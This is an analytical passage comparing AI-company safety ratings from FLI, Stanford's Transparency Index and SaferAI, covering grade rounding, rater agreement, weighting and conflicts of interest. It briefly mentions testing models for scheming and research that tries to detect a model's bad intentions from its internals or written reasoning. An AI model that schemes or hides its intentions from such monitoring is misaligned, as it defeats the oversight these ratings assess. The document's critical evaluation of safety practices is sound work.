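Real incidents are a useful check on benchmarks, but the ones recorded here are hard to compare. Mistral's only entry is the theft of its source code by hackers, while OpenAI and Google face several lawsuits over users' suicides. A product with more users will also probably be involved in more incidents even if it's equally safe, and the definition doesn't adjust for that.

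The other new indicator, "Military Use of AI", covers what a company supplies to armed forces and what limits it sets. FLI warns panel members that the evidence varies in strength and that companies dispute some of it. The sheet lists Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It also lists press reports that Claude may have played a part in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, that was struck in February 2026. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this.

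According to FLI, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. Yet the sheet also describes defence contracts at xAI and Mistral, and Mistral's chief executive told reporters that how customers deploy its models is "not our business". Because reviewers explicitly applied this indicator to only one company, it can't yet be used to compare the nine.

### What the panel decided in July 2026

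| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
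| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The best grade in the table is Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing. Anthropic is the only company that publishes both its system prompts and a behaviour specification, and reviewers also considered its engagement with regulation generally positive. They were more critical of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders speak of the dangers of AI while the companies resist or complicate safety legislation.

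The three leaders got the same letter grade in Risk Assessment for somewhat different strengths. Two reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the broadest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research autonomously. Google DeepMind's published reports were a little less detailed. One reviewer argued that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to test. xAI's testing had "gaping holes", including no data on its models' ability to do AI research, and the remaining companies published little or nothing to assess.

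DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no safety framework of their own. All four had signed collective commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still got a D- for Safety Frameworks because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Reviewers often complained that, at companies with a framework, nobody clearly has the power to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI names no decision-maker. Reviewers also objected that companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause development.

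Expert reviewers treated missing evidence differently when they graded governance. FLI found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Mistral, but also no reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Some reviewers saw nothing to evaluate, while others noted the absence of incidents. All three companies got an F, which could mean that their staff have no protection or only that outsiders know very little about the companies.

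Existential Safety has the lowest grades. The panel found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. These companies scored above the others because of their research and their support for outside researchers, but several reviewers doubted the research programmes too. Much of this work tries to detect bad intentions by studying a model's internals or its written reasoning, and one reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention". These doubts depend on judgements about which research will work, and a panel with different members might well have graded it differently.

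xAI got an F in Current Harms mainly because of the sexualised images. Meta got a D-, largely for its record on children's safety, including a $375 million penalty in New Mexico. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, so the verdict covers more than the AI products the indicator is supposed to assess. Because there were no benchmark results for Meta, this record probably counted for more than it would have at another company.

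### From scores to letters

On FLI's scale, a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a C- 1.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. The published grades match the companies' averages only if each average is rounded down to the nearest letter value. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+ and becomes a C, while xAI's 0.65 is 0.05 short of a D- and becomes an F.

Rounding to the nearest letter grade would have changed six of the nine grades. Anthropic would have received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would have failed. The two findings most likely to make headlines, that no company beat a C+ and that three failed, depend on rounding down. That choice is defensible, but the scores are better than the letter grades for comparing companies.

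The domain letters are also rounded down, and the overall score uses the more precise numbers behind them. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The letters alone would put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai, 0.68 to 0.57, but Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead. FLI publishes only letters for the domains, so readers can't tell which domains put Z.ai ahead.

The text of the report is less reliable than its table. The text gives OpenAI a C+, which breaks the rounding rule, and refers to "eight companies" before naming nine. Its statement that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety is true, but the best grade there is a D+. The introduction to the Governance domain describes information sharing and public messaging instead of company structure and whistleblowing.

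Other slips could mislead somebody judging a particular company:

- FLI's summary praises Meta because its bug bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", while the grading sheet limits the programme to privacy and security.
- The text calls OpenAI the only company to disclose how its outside testing relates to internal use of a model. The sheet records that Meta's outside tests were finished before broad internal deployment, while OpenAI's came afterwards.
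- The text attributes to xAI a commitment to military AI "without ideological constraints". In the sheet, those are the words of the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

The panel graded from the sheets, so mistakes in the summary probably didn't affect the grades. The odd benchmark averages for Google are more concerning because the reviewers had them when grading.

### Four editions

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
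|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |
| *Number of indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

(FLI's own list of past editions dates the first one to November 2024.)

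The first two editions are the hardest to compare because the list of indicators shrank by about a fifth between them, which may partly explain Meta's rise from an F to a D. The last two are easier to compare because FLI kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and most of the panel. But it added the indicators on incidents and military use, revised some survey questions and put more material on American state laws into the grading sheets.

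Letter grades also don't show how far a company moved. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but it missed another C+ by only 0.02 points. xAI and DeepSeek fell much further. Both had a D in December 2025, which requires at least 1.0, so xAI lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53. xAI's drop coincided with the Grok images, a new indicator that counts such incidents, and its failure to answer the survey. The published grades don't show how much each of these contributed.

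Meta needed only a small gain to climb from sixth place to fourth because both companies directly ahead of it fell. Anthropic has ranked first in every edition and has had the same letter grade since July 2025, though its practices changed in that time. Reviewers criticised it for weakening its framework but credited other work.

FLI published the previous winter edition in December, so anyone using these grades at the end of 2026 or later should check for a fifth edition.

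### Does the index treat open developers unfairly?

Mistral has objected that the method doesn't suit developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The objection has some merit. One indicator is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, and a company that gives away its weights can hardly do that. Outsiders also learn less from a published system prompt when customers write their own. And by releasing the weights, an open developer gives up most of the ability to watch for misuse and withdraw the model, which a company selling access to a closed model keeps.

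FLI would presumably answer that this loss of control is a real risk and that a safety rating should count it. The index also rewards openness in one indicator, on user privacy, which gives credit to companies whose customers can run a powerful model on their own machines.

Most of Mistral's low grades have little to do with open weights. A company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework, set up a whistleblowing channel or answer a survey. Testing for dangerous capabilities before release is arguably more important for an open developer, since it can't recall a model afterwards.

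Two other companies in the index also release the weights of their leading models, and both scored higher than Mistral's 0.33, Z.ai with 0.88 and DeepSeek with 0.47. Their models also refused far more of the requests in AIR-Bench, scoring 0.94 for Z.ai and 0.78 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.40 for Mistral. These Chinese competitors have shown that an open model can come with such refusals, though Mistral might reply that it leaves them to its customers.

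Current Harms is the domain where open weights matter most directly. Even if the panel had given Mistral a 2.0 there, a solid C, its overall score would still have been below the 0.7 needed for a D-.

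## Scoring what companies disclose

The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel judge how good a company's practices are, while scorers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index check only what the company has made public. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that can serve many different products.) The index has 100 indicators, each covering a particular piece of information, and a company gets one point if it has published that information and none otherwise. Publishing a change log therefore earns the same one point as publishing tests of a model's dangers.

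Wan and colleagues sort the indicators into three domains. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover how a company builds its model, including training data, computing power, energy use and cost. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens after release, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average company earned 27% of the upstream points, 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points.

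### What earns a point

Each indicator consists of a short question, notes on what counts as an answer, and an invented example of a good answer. For "Data size", the question is whether the company discloses the size of the data it used to build the model. Under the notes, the company must give an amount to at least one significant figure, in a suitable unit such as tokens (fragments of text a model processes), with separate figures for text, images and audio. Data the company acquired but didn't use doesn't count.

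IBM reported 12 trillion tokens for its Granite models and got the point, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. (CRFM, the Center for Research on Foundation Models, runs the index.) IBM also got the point in the previous edition, which used very similar wording, when it reported 2.5 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024).

Anthropic scored no points for disclosing the size of Claude 4's training data or for the other four indicators on the data's properties. It did score the point for disclosing how it acquires data. Its disclosure, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists public web pages, third parties, paid contractors, users who opted in and data generated inside the company.

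IBM and Anthropic did equally well on risk mitigation. To get the point for "Mitigations efficacy", a developer must evaluate the effect of the safeguards it added after the main stage of training and publish the result. Only IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI got this point. Google missed it, although it got a point for listing its safeguards. The score doesn't measure whether IBM's or Anthropic's safeguards work better, or account for the fact that Claude probably needs stronger ones because it is a much more capable model.

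Companies can also earn points by disclosing that they didn't do something. IBM got five of its first ten points by explaining that it had trained on no customer data and had commissioned no new data from human workers. It got another point partly by saying that a contract forbids it to disclose what it pays one supplier. A company that does use human workers can get the point on their pay and protections by disclosing that it doesn't know what those are.

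A company that admits to having run no safety tests seems unable to score on the main risk evaluation indicator, because the developer has to test the model before release and publish the results at the same time as the model. The indicator on outside evaluation only requires a company to disclose which parties it hired to evaluate risks, so scorers might conceivably accept "none", as they did for IBM's human-generated data.

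A company that has run tests, though, can meet the criterion by disclosing any result. IBM published scores for one Granite model of 0.87 on deception and 0.81 on leaking personal information, where higher is better, but much lower scores would also have met the criterion.

### Who writes the report

For the 2025 edition, the index team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit a report on what was their flagship model in May 2025. These companies had four weeks to answer all 100 questions and could request up to two more weeks. Two team members then scored each answer independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The team included one author who later moved to Google.

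All the companies, including those that hadn't submitted a report, then received their provisional scores and had a week to respond. Many kept arguing after the week was up, by email and in meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added something on 18.9 indicators. Their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average score, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

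The team used public documents to write reports for six companies that had refused to submit one but were too important to leave out. An AI agent built on Claude 4 searched the same kinds of sources. For an average of 13 indicators per company, it found relevant material that the researchers had missed, and for 8 it missed material they had found. The researchers still had to check what it found, because some of it only looked relevant.

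Ten companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, did not take part and received no score. One of the ten argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit a business that sells to other businesses, though the three top scorers in 2025 all sell to other businesses.

Refusing to write a report appears to lower a company's score. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the six that didn't. Part of the reason is that the team can't find information that nobody has published, such as an organisation chart. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points.

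But the companies that refused also seem to be less open in the first place. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators for which the evidence has to be public anyway, such as a model's terms of use. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is about a quarter, while the gap in total scores is more than half, so a good deal of the difference probably comes from who wrote the report. (Six indicators is a small sample, admittedly.)

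### Three editions

In October 2023 the team scored ten companies from public information alone. Stanford HAI reported that the average was 37 and the best scores ranged from 47 to 54. For the second edition, in May 2024, companies wrote their own reports on the same 100 indicators. The average among 14 companies rose to 58 and the top score to 85, and the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. Much of the increase came from the reports, in which companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, though not necessarily because of the index.

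In 2025 the average fell to 40.69, which some accounts give as 40 and others as 41.

| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 | Report written by | Points on risks and model mitigations (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | Company | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team | 7 |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company | 3 |
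| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Index team | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Index team | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Index team | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | New | Index team | 0 |

The paper gives two different scores for Anthropic, 43 and 46, and two for Meta, 28 and 31. Only the higher figures reproduce the published average.

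Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI from second to fifth.

### How far disclosure really fell

Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reported the drop from 58 to 40 as a decline in disclosure, but Exame warned readers that the criteria had changed. Wan and colleagues name several possible causes, including different indicators, companies and ways of reporting, as well as real changes in what companies disclose. The published scores can be used to roughly separate some of these causes.

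The average for the nine companies in both editions fell five or six points, from about 55 to 49. About two-thirds of the 17-point drop in the overall average came from changes in which companies were included, rather than from any company disclosing less. Five companies that had averaged more than 60 left the index, and four newcomers averaged 21.5.

The remaining five or six points also have mixed causes. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and Mistral's score fell the most of any company. The seven companies that wrote their own reports both times lost less than two points on average. Some of their scores changed much more, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, while Meta and OpenAI lost a combined 43.

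The new indicators' contribution is much harder to estimate. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, the team reworked 36, and nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources, and they can get credit for naming the supplier that holds information they lack. To measure the net effect, someone would have to score the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 questions.

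There is solid evidence that particular companies withdrew particular information. Wan and colleagues looked at companies and indicators that had stayed the same, and found several examples:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024, and named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had put at 1.2 trillion tokens.
- Meta had said that it used 16,000 chips of a given type. For Llama 4, the model scored in 2025, it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips.

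Meta also released no technical report for Llama 4. Disclosure clearly got worse at Meta, and probably at OpenAI too, but the fall from 58 to 40 greatly exaggerates the change at the typical company.

### What IBM's 95 means

IBM scored 95 because it gave adequate answers on 95 topics. The score is not evidence that its models are safe. IBM estimates that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million to build. If such a model poses little danger, its small size is a more likely reason than how much IBM disclosed about it.

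The total is also a poor guide to how much a company discloses about safety. Only ten indicators fall under risks and model mitigations, although some others, such as whistleblower protection, are relevant too. Writer scored 72 overall but only four out of ten on these indicators. OpenAI scored seven out of ten on them but 35 overall, mostly because it discloses almost nothing about its training data and computing power. The score on these ten indicators is much more useful than the total to a reader who cares about dangerous models.

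A zero is also ambiguous, because the company may have done nothing, not published what it did, or published it late. Google isn't among the four companies that got the point for testing risks before release and publishing the results at release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Google's model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 came out significantly late, so its zero may reflect late publication rather than a lack of testing.

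Yes-or-no scoring also gives no credit for a partial answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind report their tests for chemical and biological risks, and marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. It also recorded the best current practice on each criterion, much like SaferAI's peer ceiling. With three levels, a company can see how close it is to satisfying a criterion, but scorers can disagree about two boundaries instead of one.

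### Why score disclosure at all

The strongest reason for scoring disclosure is that outsiders can check the result. For each indicator, Stanford publishes the company's answer, the score and the reason for it, so anyone who disagrees can identify exactly what they dispute. Nobody can do that with a panel's letter grades when the individual marks are confidential. Outsiders can't verify IBM's claim that it trained on 12 trillion tokens, but because the claim is specific and public, an auditor or a former employee could contradict it.

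The other ratings also depend on disclosure. SaferAI can only score safety frameworks that companies have published. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one of the evidence sheets for its panel, includes page counts. Anthropic's model card ran to 122 pages, with 36 on severe risks and two on outside evaluations. If Anthropic stopped publishing such documents, the panel would have far less to grade.

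Companies give reasons for withholding information. Anthropic cites competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argues that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help bad actors.

Wan and colleagues answer that transparency is mostly a matter of choice, because companies' scores vary so widely. This is only partly convincing, because IBM and Writer may have much less to lose from disclosure. Writer says its models cost only $7–8 million, and the developers whose models are thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it.

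The companies' case for withholding information is much weaker when the information is about safety. A competitor can't learn how to build the model from a whistleblowing policy or the results of a risk test. Eight of the thirteen companies even disclose how they protect their model weights from theft. Anthropic and Google are among them, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

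## Testing whether a rating is reliable and independent

A rating is reliable if the result would stay about the same with different raters, different weights or slightly different methods. SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the team behind the Transparency Index publish enough numbers for readers to test much of this in a spreadsheet.

### Do different raters agree?

Five companies appear in SaferAI's paper, in FLI's index and in the Transparency Index. Ranked only against one another, they come out like this:

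| Company | SaferAI's paper | FLI, December 2025 | FLI, July 2026 | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the Transparency Index) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The order for FLI's December 2025 edition comes from Fortune (2025).

A rank correlation measures how closely two of these columns agree, from 1 if the orders match to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's version is 1 − 6D/(n³ − n), where n is the number of companies and D is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. SaferAI's paper and FLI's July 2026 edition rank the five companies in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind change places. D is therefore 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

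Five companies are too few for a correlation of 0.9 to show much. Of the 120 possible orders, five give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a random ranking would do this well one time in 24. The figure also depends on which FLI edition is used. The same SaferAI scores have a correlation of only 0.7 with the December 2025 edition, in which Meta trailed xAI, and a random ranking would match or beat that about one time in nine. The Transparency Index has a correlation of 0.9 with FLI's July 2026 edition and 0.7 with SaferAI's paper.

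FLI and the Transparency Index both rate the same eight companies, which makes for a better test. Their rankings have a correlation of 0.79, which random orderings would reach less than one time in 40. They disagree most about DeepSeek, which ranks fourth of the eight for disclosure in the Transparency Index but seventh in FLI's ratings.

For most purposes, comparing the companies pair by pair is more useful. Five companies make ten pairs, and the latest scores from all three raters put eight of them in the same order. Anthropic scores above the other four companies, xAI scores below the other four, and OpenAI scores above Meta. The raters disagree about whether Google ranks above OpenAI and whether it ranks above Meta.

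Some of this agreement is not independent, because FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its own six domains. It seems to have used SaferAI's scores as well in 2025, though not in 2026. *Indicator Risk Governance* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists percentages for five companies on what appear to be SaferAI's criteria. Anthropic had 48% for risk governance there and 49% in SaferAI's later paper, while OpenAI had 38% and then 35%, xAI 23% and 16%, Google DeepMind 16% and 12%, and Meta 15% in both.

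A rater with different criteria would be a better check, and UC Berkeley's April 2026 assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta may provide one. eWeek reports that the assessors wanted stronger controls in areas such as risk assessment and the management of models after release. The "high-priority practices" they looked for probably come from Berkeley's own risk-management guide, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). eWeek gives no scores or ranking, so the assessment can't be added to the table. Even a ranking identical to FLI's would be weak evidence, since a random ordering of four companies would match it one time in 24.

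Anyone comparing ranks should copy them from the rater's own table, because news reports can get them wrong. The agency report *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, carried by NDTV, lists DeepSeek as fifth and Z.ai as eighth in FLI's July 2026 edition. In fact, Z.ai was fifth and DeepSeek eighth, and the same article correctly says earlier that xAI, in seventh place, was just ahead of DeepSeek.

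### Why raters disagree about Google

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and FLI also scored Google DeepMind well above Meta, at 2.01 to 1.32. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on what the frameworks explicitly promise. Meta's framework sets out concrete threat scenarios and the steps that could lead to each catastrophe, which earned it 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of the twelve. The framework also has more detailed commitments on monitoring a model after release. Other raters give credit for safety research and model cards, which SaferAI doesn't count.

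Investors have long had a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six ESG raters and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between their ratings. Differences in how raters assessed the same subject (measurement) accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in which subjects they covered (scope) for 38%, and differences in how much importance they gave each subject (weight) for 6%.

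The AI raters' correlations look better than these, but five companies are far too few to conclude that AI ratings are more consistent. There is no comparable breakdown for AI ratings, but readers can still ask which of the three sources explains a particular disagreement.

The Transparency Index puts Google ahead of OpenAI largely because many of its 100 indicators cover subjects that FLI's panel doesn't grade, such as training data and computing power. On the ten indicators for risks and model mitigations alone, OpenAI and Anthropic each have seven points, Google has three, Meta has one and xAI has none. That order no longer conflicts with FLI's.

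The disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind is harder to explain. FLI's Safety Frameworks domain covers roughly the same topics as SaferAI's paper and uses SaferAI's own indicators, but the panel still gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, so scope can't be the whole explanation. The panel may have judged or weighted the same commitments differently. It was also reading later documents, since Google DeepMind had by then added material on manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to its framework. To settle this, somebody would have to score the same versions by both methods.

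### Changing the weights

Weights may have caused only 6% of the disagreement among ESG raters, but they can still decide a close contest. The simplest test is to leave out one part of the score at a time and average the rest. For SaferAI's paper, this gives the following percentages:

| Company | Published score | Without identification | Without analysis | Without treatment | Without governance |
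|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 29.3 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 33.7 | 35.0 | 31.7 | 32.7 |
| G42 | 24 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 24.3 | 19.7 |
| Meta | 21 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 18.3 | 23.3 |
| xAI | 16 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 19.7 | 16.0 |

(SaferAI publishes the dimension scores as whole numbers, so differences of less than a point may come from rounding.)

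Most of the middle of SaferAI's ranking depends on weighting all four dimensions equally. If governance is left out, Meta and Google DeepMind tie at 23.3% and both overtake G42. Leaving out analysis moves Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, and leaving out treatment moves even xAI ahead of Google DeepMind. Microsoft, which isn't in the table, would beat both Meta and Google DeepMind if identification were left out. The top and bottom of the ranking are more stable. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every version, though OpenAI comes first without governance, and Magic, Naver and Cohere always take the bottom three.

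Readers can also test a ranking by working out how much a weight has to change before two companies swap places. SaferAI gives governance 25% of the total, and Anthropic leads OpenAI as long as that share stays above about 19%, with the other dimensions splitting the rest equally. A reader who gives promises about committees and risk officers a bit less weight than SaferAI does could reasonably rank OpenAI above Anthropic.

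The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) ranking of the five shared companies is much harder to change by reweighting the domains. In all six domains, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and the same pattern continues through Meta to xAI. Reweighting these grades therefore can't reverse the order. The one exception comes from Risk Assessment, where the top three companies all have a C+ but FLI says OpenAI leads. OpenAI could rank first if that domain carried almost all the weight.

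Grader bias is another possible explanation for such a tidy pattern. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall opinion of a company influences the company's scores on particular subjects. FLI's panel members may grade Anthropic more generously in one domain because it impressed them in another. The effect may be small, since members grade only the domains they know, but nobody outside FLI can check.

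The lower part of FLI's ranking is fragile. Z.ai ranked above Alibaba with a score of 0.88 to Alibaba's 0.87, although Z.ai's published domain grades have a lower average. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could raise a company's total by 0.01 just by changing a single grade from a C- to a C.

xAI's seventh place depends heavily on Current Harms, where it has an F and the two Chinese companies have a C-. Readers can't recompute the totals exactly without that domain, because each letter covers a range of scores, but they can work out limits. xAI would have between 0.64 and 0.78, and Z.ai and Alibaba would each have between 0.64 and 0.72. Any of the three could come out on top.

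A difference between two companies is fairly safe to report if raters with different methods agree on it and no sensible change of weights reverses it. Anthropic and OpenAI's lead over Meta and xAI meets both conditions. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is robust in FLI's index but not in SaferAI's. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is robust within FLI's index, but SaferAI ranks Meta higher, so anyone who cites that lead should name the rater.

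### Would other judges give the same grades?

To check how consistently the judges within one rating scheme grade, the usual method is to have several of them grade the same companies separately and then measure how much their grades differ. Comparing one scheme's ratings with another's doesn't show this.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps its reviewers' separate grades confidential, so nobody else can calculate how closely they agree. Suppose four reviewers grade a company in one domain. Four Cs average 2.0, and so do two Bs and two Ds, but with the split grades, replacing one reviewer could easily change the result. FLI acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting reviewers choose their own weights makes full consistency harder to achieve.

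Confidentiality probably helps reviewers to be frank about companies whose staff they meet professionally. FLI could still publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without names, so that readers would know whether a C was unanimous. Some readers might guess who gave which grade, because there are so few reviewers and the report quotes their comments, but that seems a small drawback compared with the benefit.

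SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, but each score is a consensus. One researcher proposed it, two others reviewed it, and Stelling and colleagues revised it until "disagreements were minimal". Readers can't tell from the final score how far apart the researchers were at the start. Reviewers who have seen a colleague propose 50% are also likely to end up close to that figure.

Because the reasons are public, though, an outsider can run the missing test by reading the quoted passage and the checklist with the score hidden, choosing one of the seven values, and comparing it with the published score. It makes sense to start with the criteria that decide the comparison at hand, such as Meta's 75% for describing its risk tolerance. If a second scorer gave Meta 25% on that criterion, Meta would lose a little over a point and drop behind Google DeepMind.

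Two people score every answer for the Transparency Index separately before discussing it, so the team could calculate an agreement rate. Scorers are likely to agree more easily on whether a company has published a number than on how good a passage is.

### Money, jobs and campaigning

The questions that FLI asks companies about their ties to outside evaluators are worth putting to the raters too.

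None of the companies pays for its own rating, so these raters avoid the best-known conflict of interest in credit rating, where the borrower usually pays the agency. They still need funding, however, which can create other conflicts. The largest gift to FLI came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015 and later founded xAI, though xAI's F doesn't suggest that his gift made FLI lenient. Before relying on SaferAI or the Transparency Index, a user should check who their donors are and whether any of them holds a stake in an AI developer.

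Help in kind can also affect a rating's independence. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which assists insiders who want to report dangers, supported FLI's research on whistleblowing policies. The group knows the subject well but has an interest in strict standards.

SaferAI's clearest conflict of interest is over G42, whose framework it helped to write. G42 came third of the twelve, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and its 38% for governance is second only to Anthropic's. Even if SaferAI's staff scored G42 fairly, a company advised by the people who set the test will probably write down what they look for. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection, and anyone can check G42's scores against the quoted passages. Having someone outside SaferAI score G42 would be a stronger safeguard. Leaving G42 out would not change the median of 18%, but it could lower the peer ceiling.

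Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the Transparency Index, started work at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. Wan and colleagues state that all scores were final when he started, that he took no further part, and that Rishi Bommasani, another lead author, independently reviewed his contributions. The review is the more important safeguard, because people generally talk to a new employer well before their first day. Google's score fell by six points in that edition, which doesn't suggest favouritism, though the total alone can't rule it out.

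FLI's conflict is one of opinion, since it campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and its president, Max Tegmark, comments publicly on the grades. Axios pointed out that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share many of its concerns. FLI says it chose the panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they, not its staff, decide the grades. It also applies the same search rules to every company and publishes the evidence. These safeguards help prevent FLI from favouring one company over another, but they do much less to counter a shared outlook, which could lower every company's grades.

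Two of the 37 indicators give companies credit for their dealings with FLI itself, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which FLI organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The survey indicator is easier to defend, because the answers give the panel information it can't get elsewhere. Companies also had ample opportunity to take part. Tegmark told AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

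The other indicator is harder to justify, because a company that thinks a ban is bad policy and says so openly loses credit in a domain called Information Sharing.

The two indicators can change a grade only slightly. If the panel weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, each would make up one-sixtieth of the total and could add at most 0.07 points. Still, xAI, which didn't answer the survey, missed a D- by slightly less than that, 0.05 points.

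The Future of Life Institute's outlook matters much more in its choice of domains. The institute says it gives existential risk strategies their own domain because it considers such planning urgent and leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it. Without that domain, Anthropic would score between 2.85 and 2.93 (a B-), and OpenAI would rise to a C+. The order of the top four would stay the same, but the headline that no company did better than a C+ would be wrong.

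## Rating Chinese developers that expand abroad

Chinese companies offer their AI models worldwide, and anyone can download the weights of several of the best ones. But foreign buyers get much less help from the ratings in judging how carefully these companies manage risk than buyers of American models do.

SaferAI doesn't score any Chinese company because none had published a safety framework when it chose its sample. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), MiniMax and 01.AI had promised to publish one by signing the Seoul commitments, while Alibaba and DeepSeek hadn't signed. Stelling and colleagues therefore left out both companies that hadn't kept the promise and companies that had never made it.

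The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades three Chinese companies and the Transparency Index scores two. Meta is a useful comparison.

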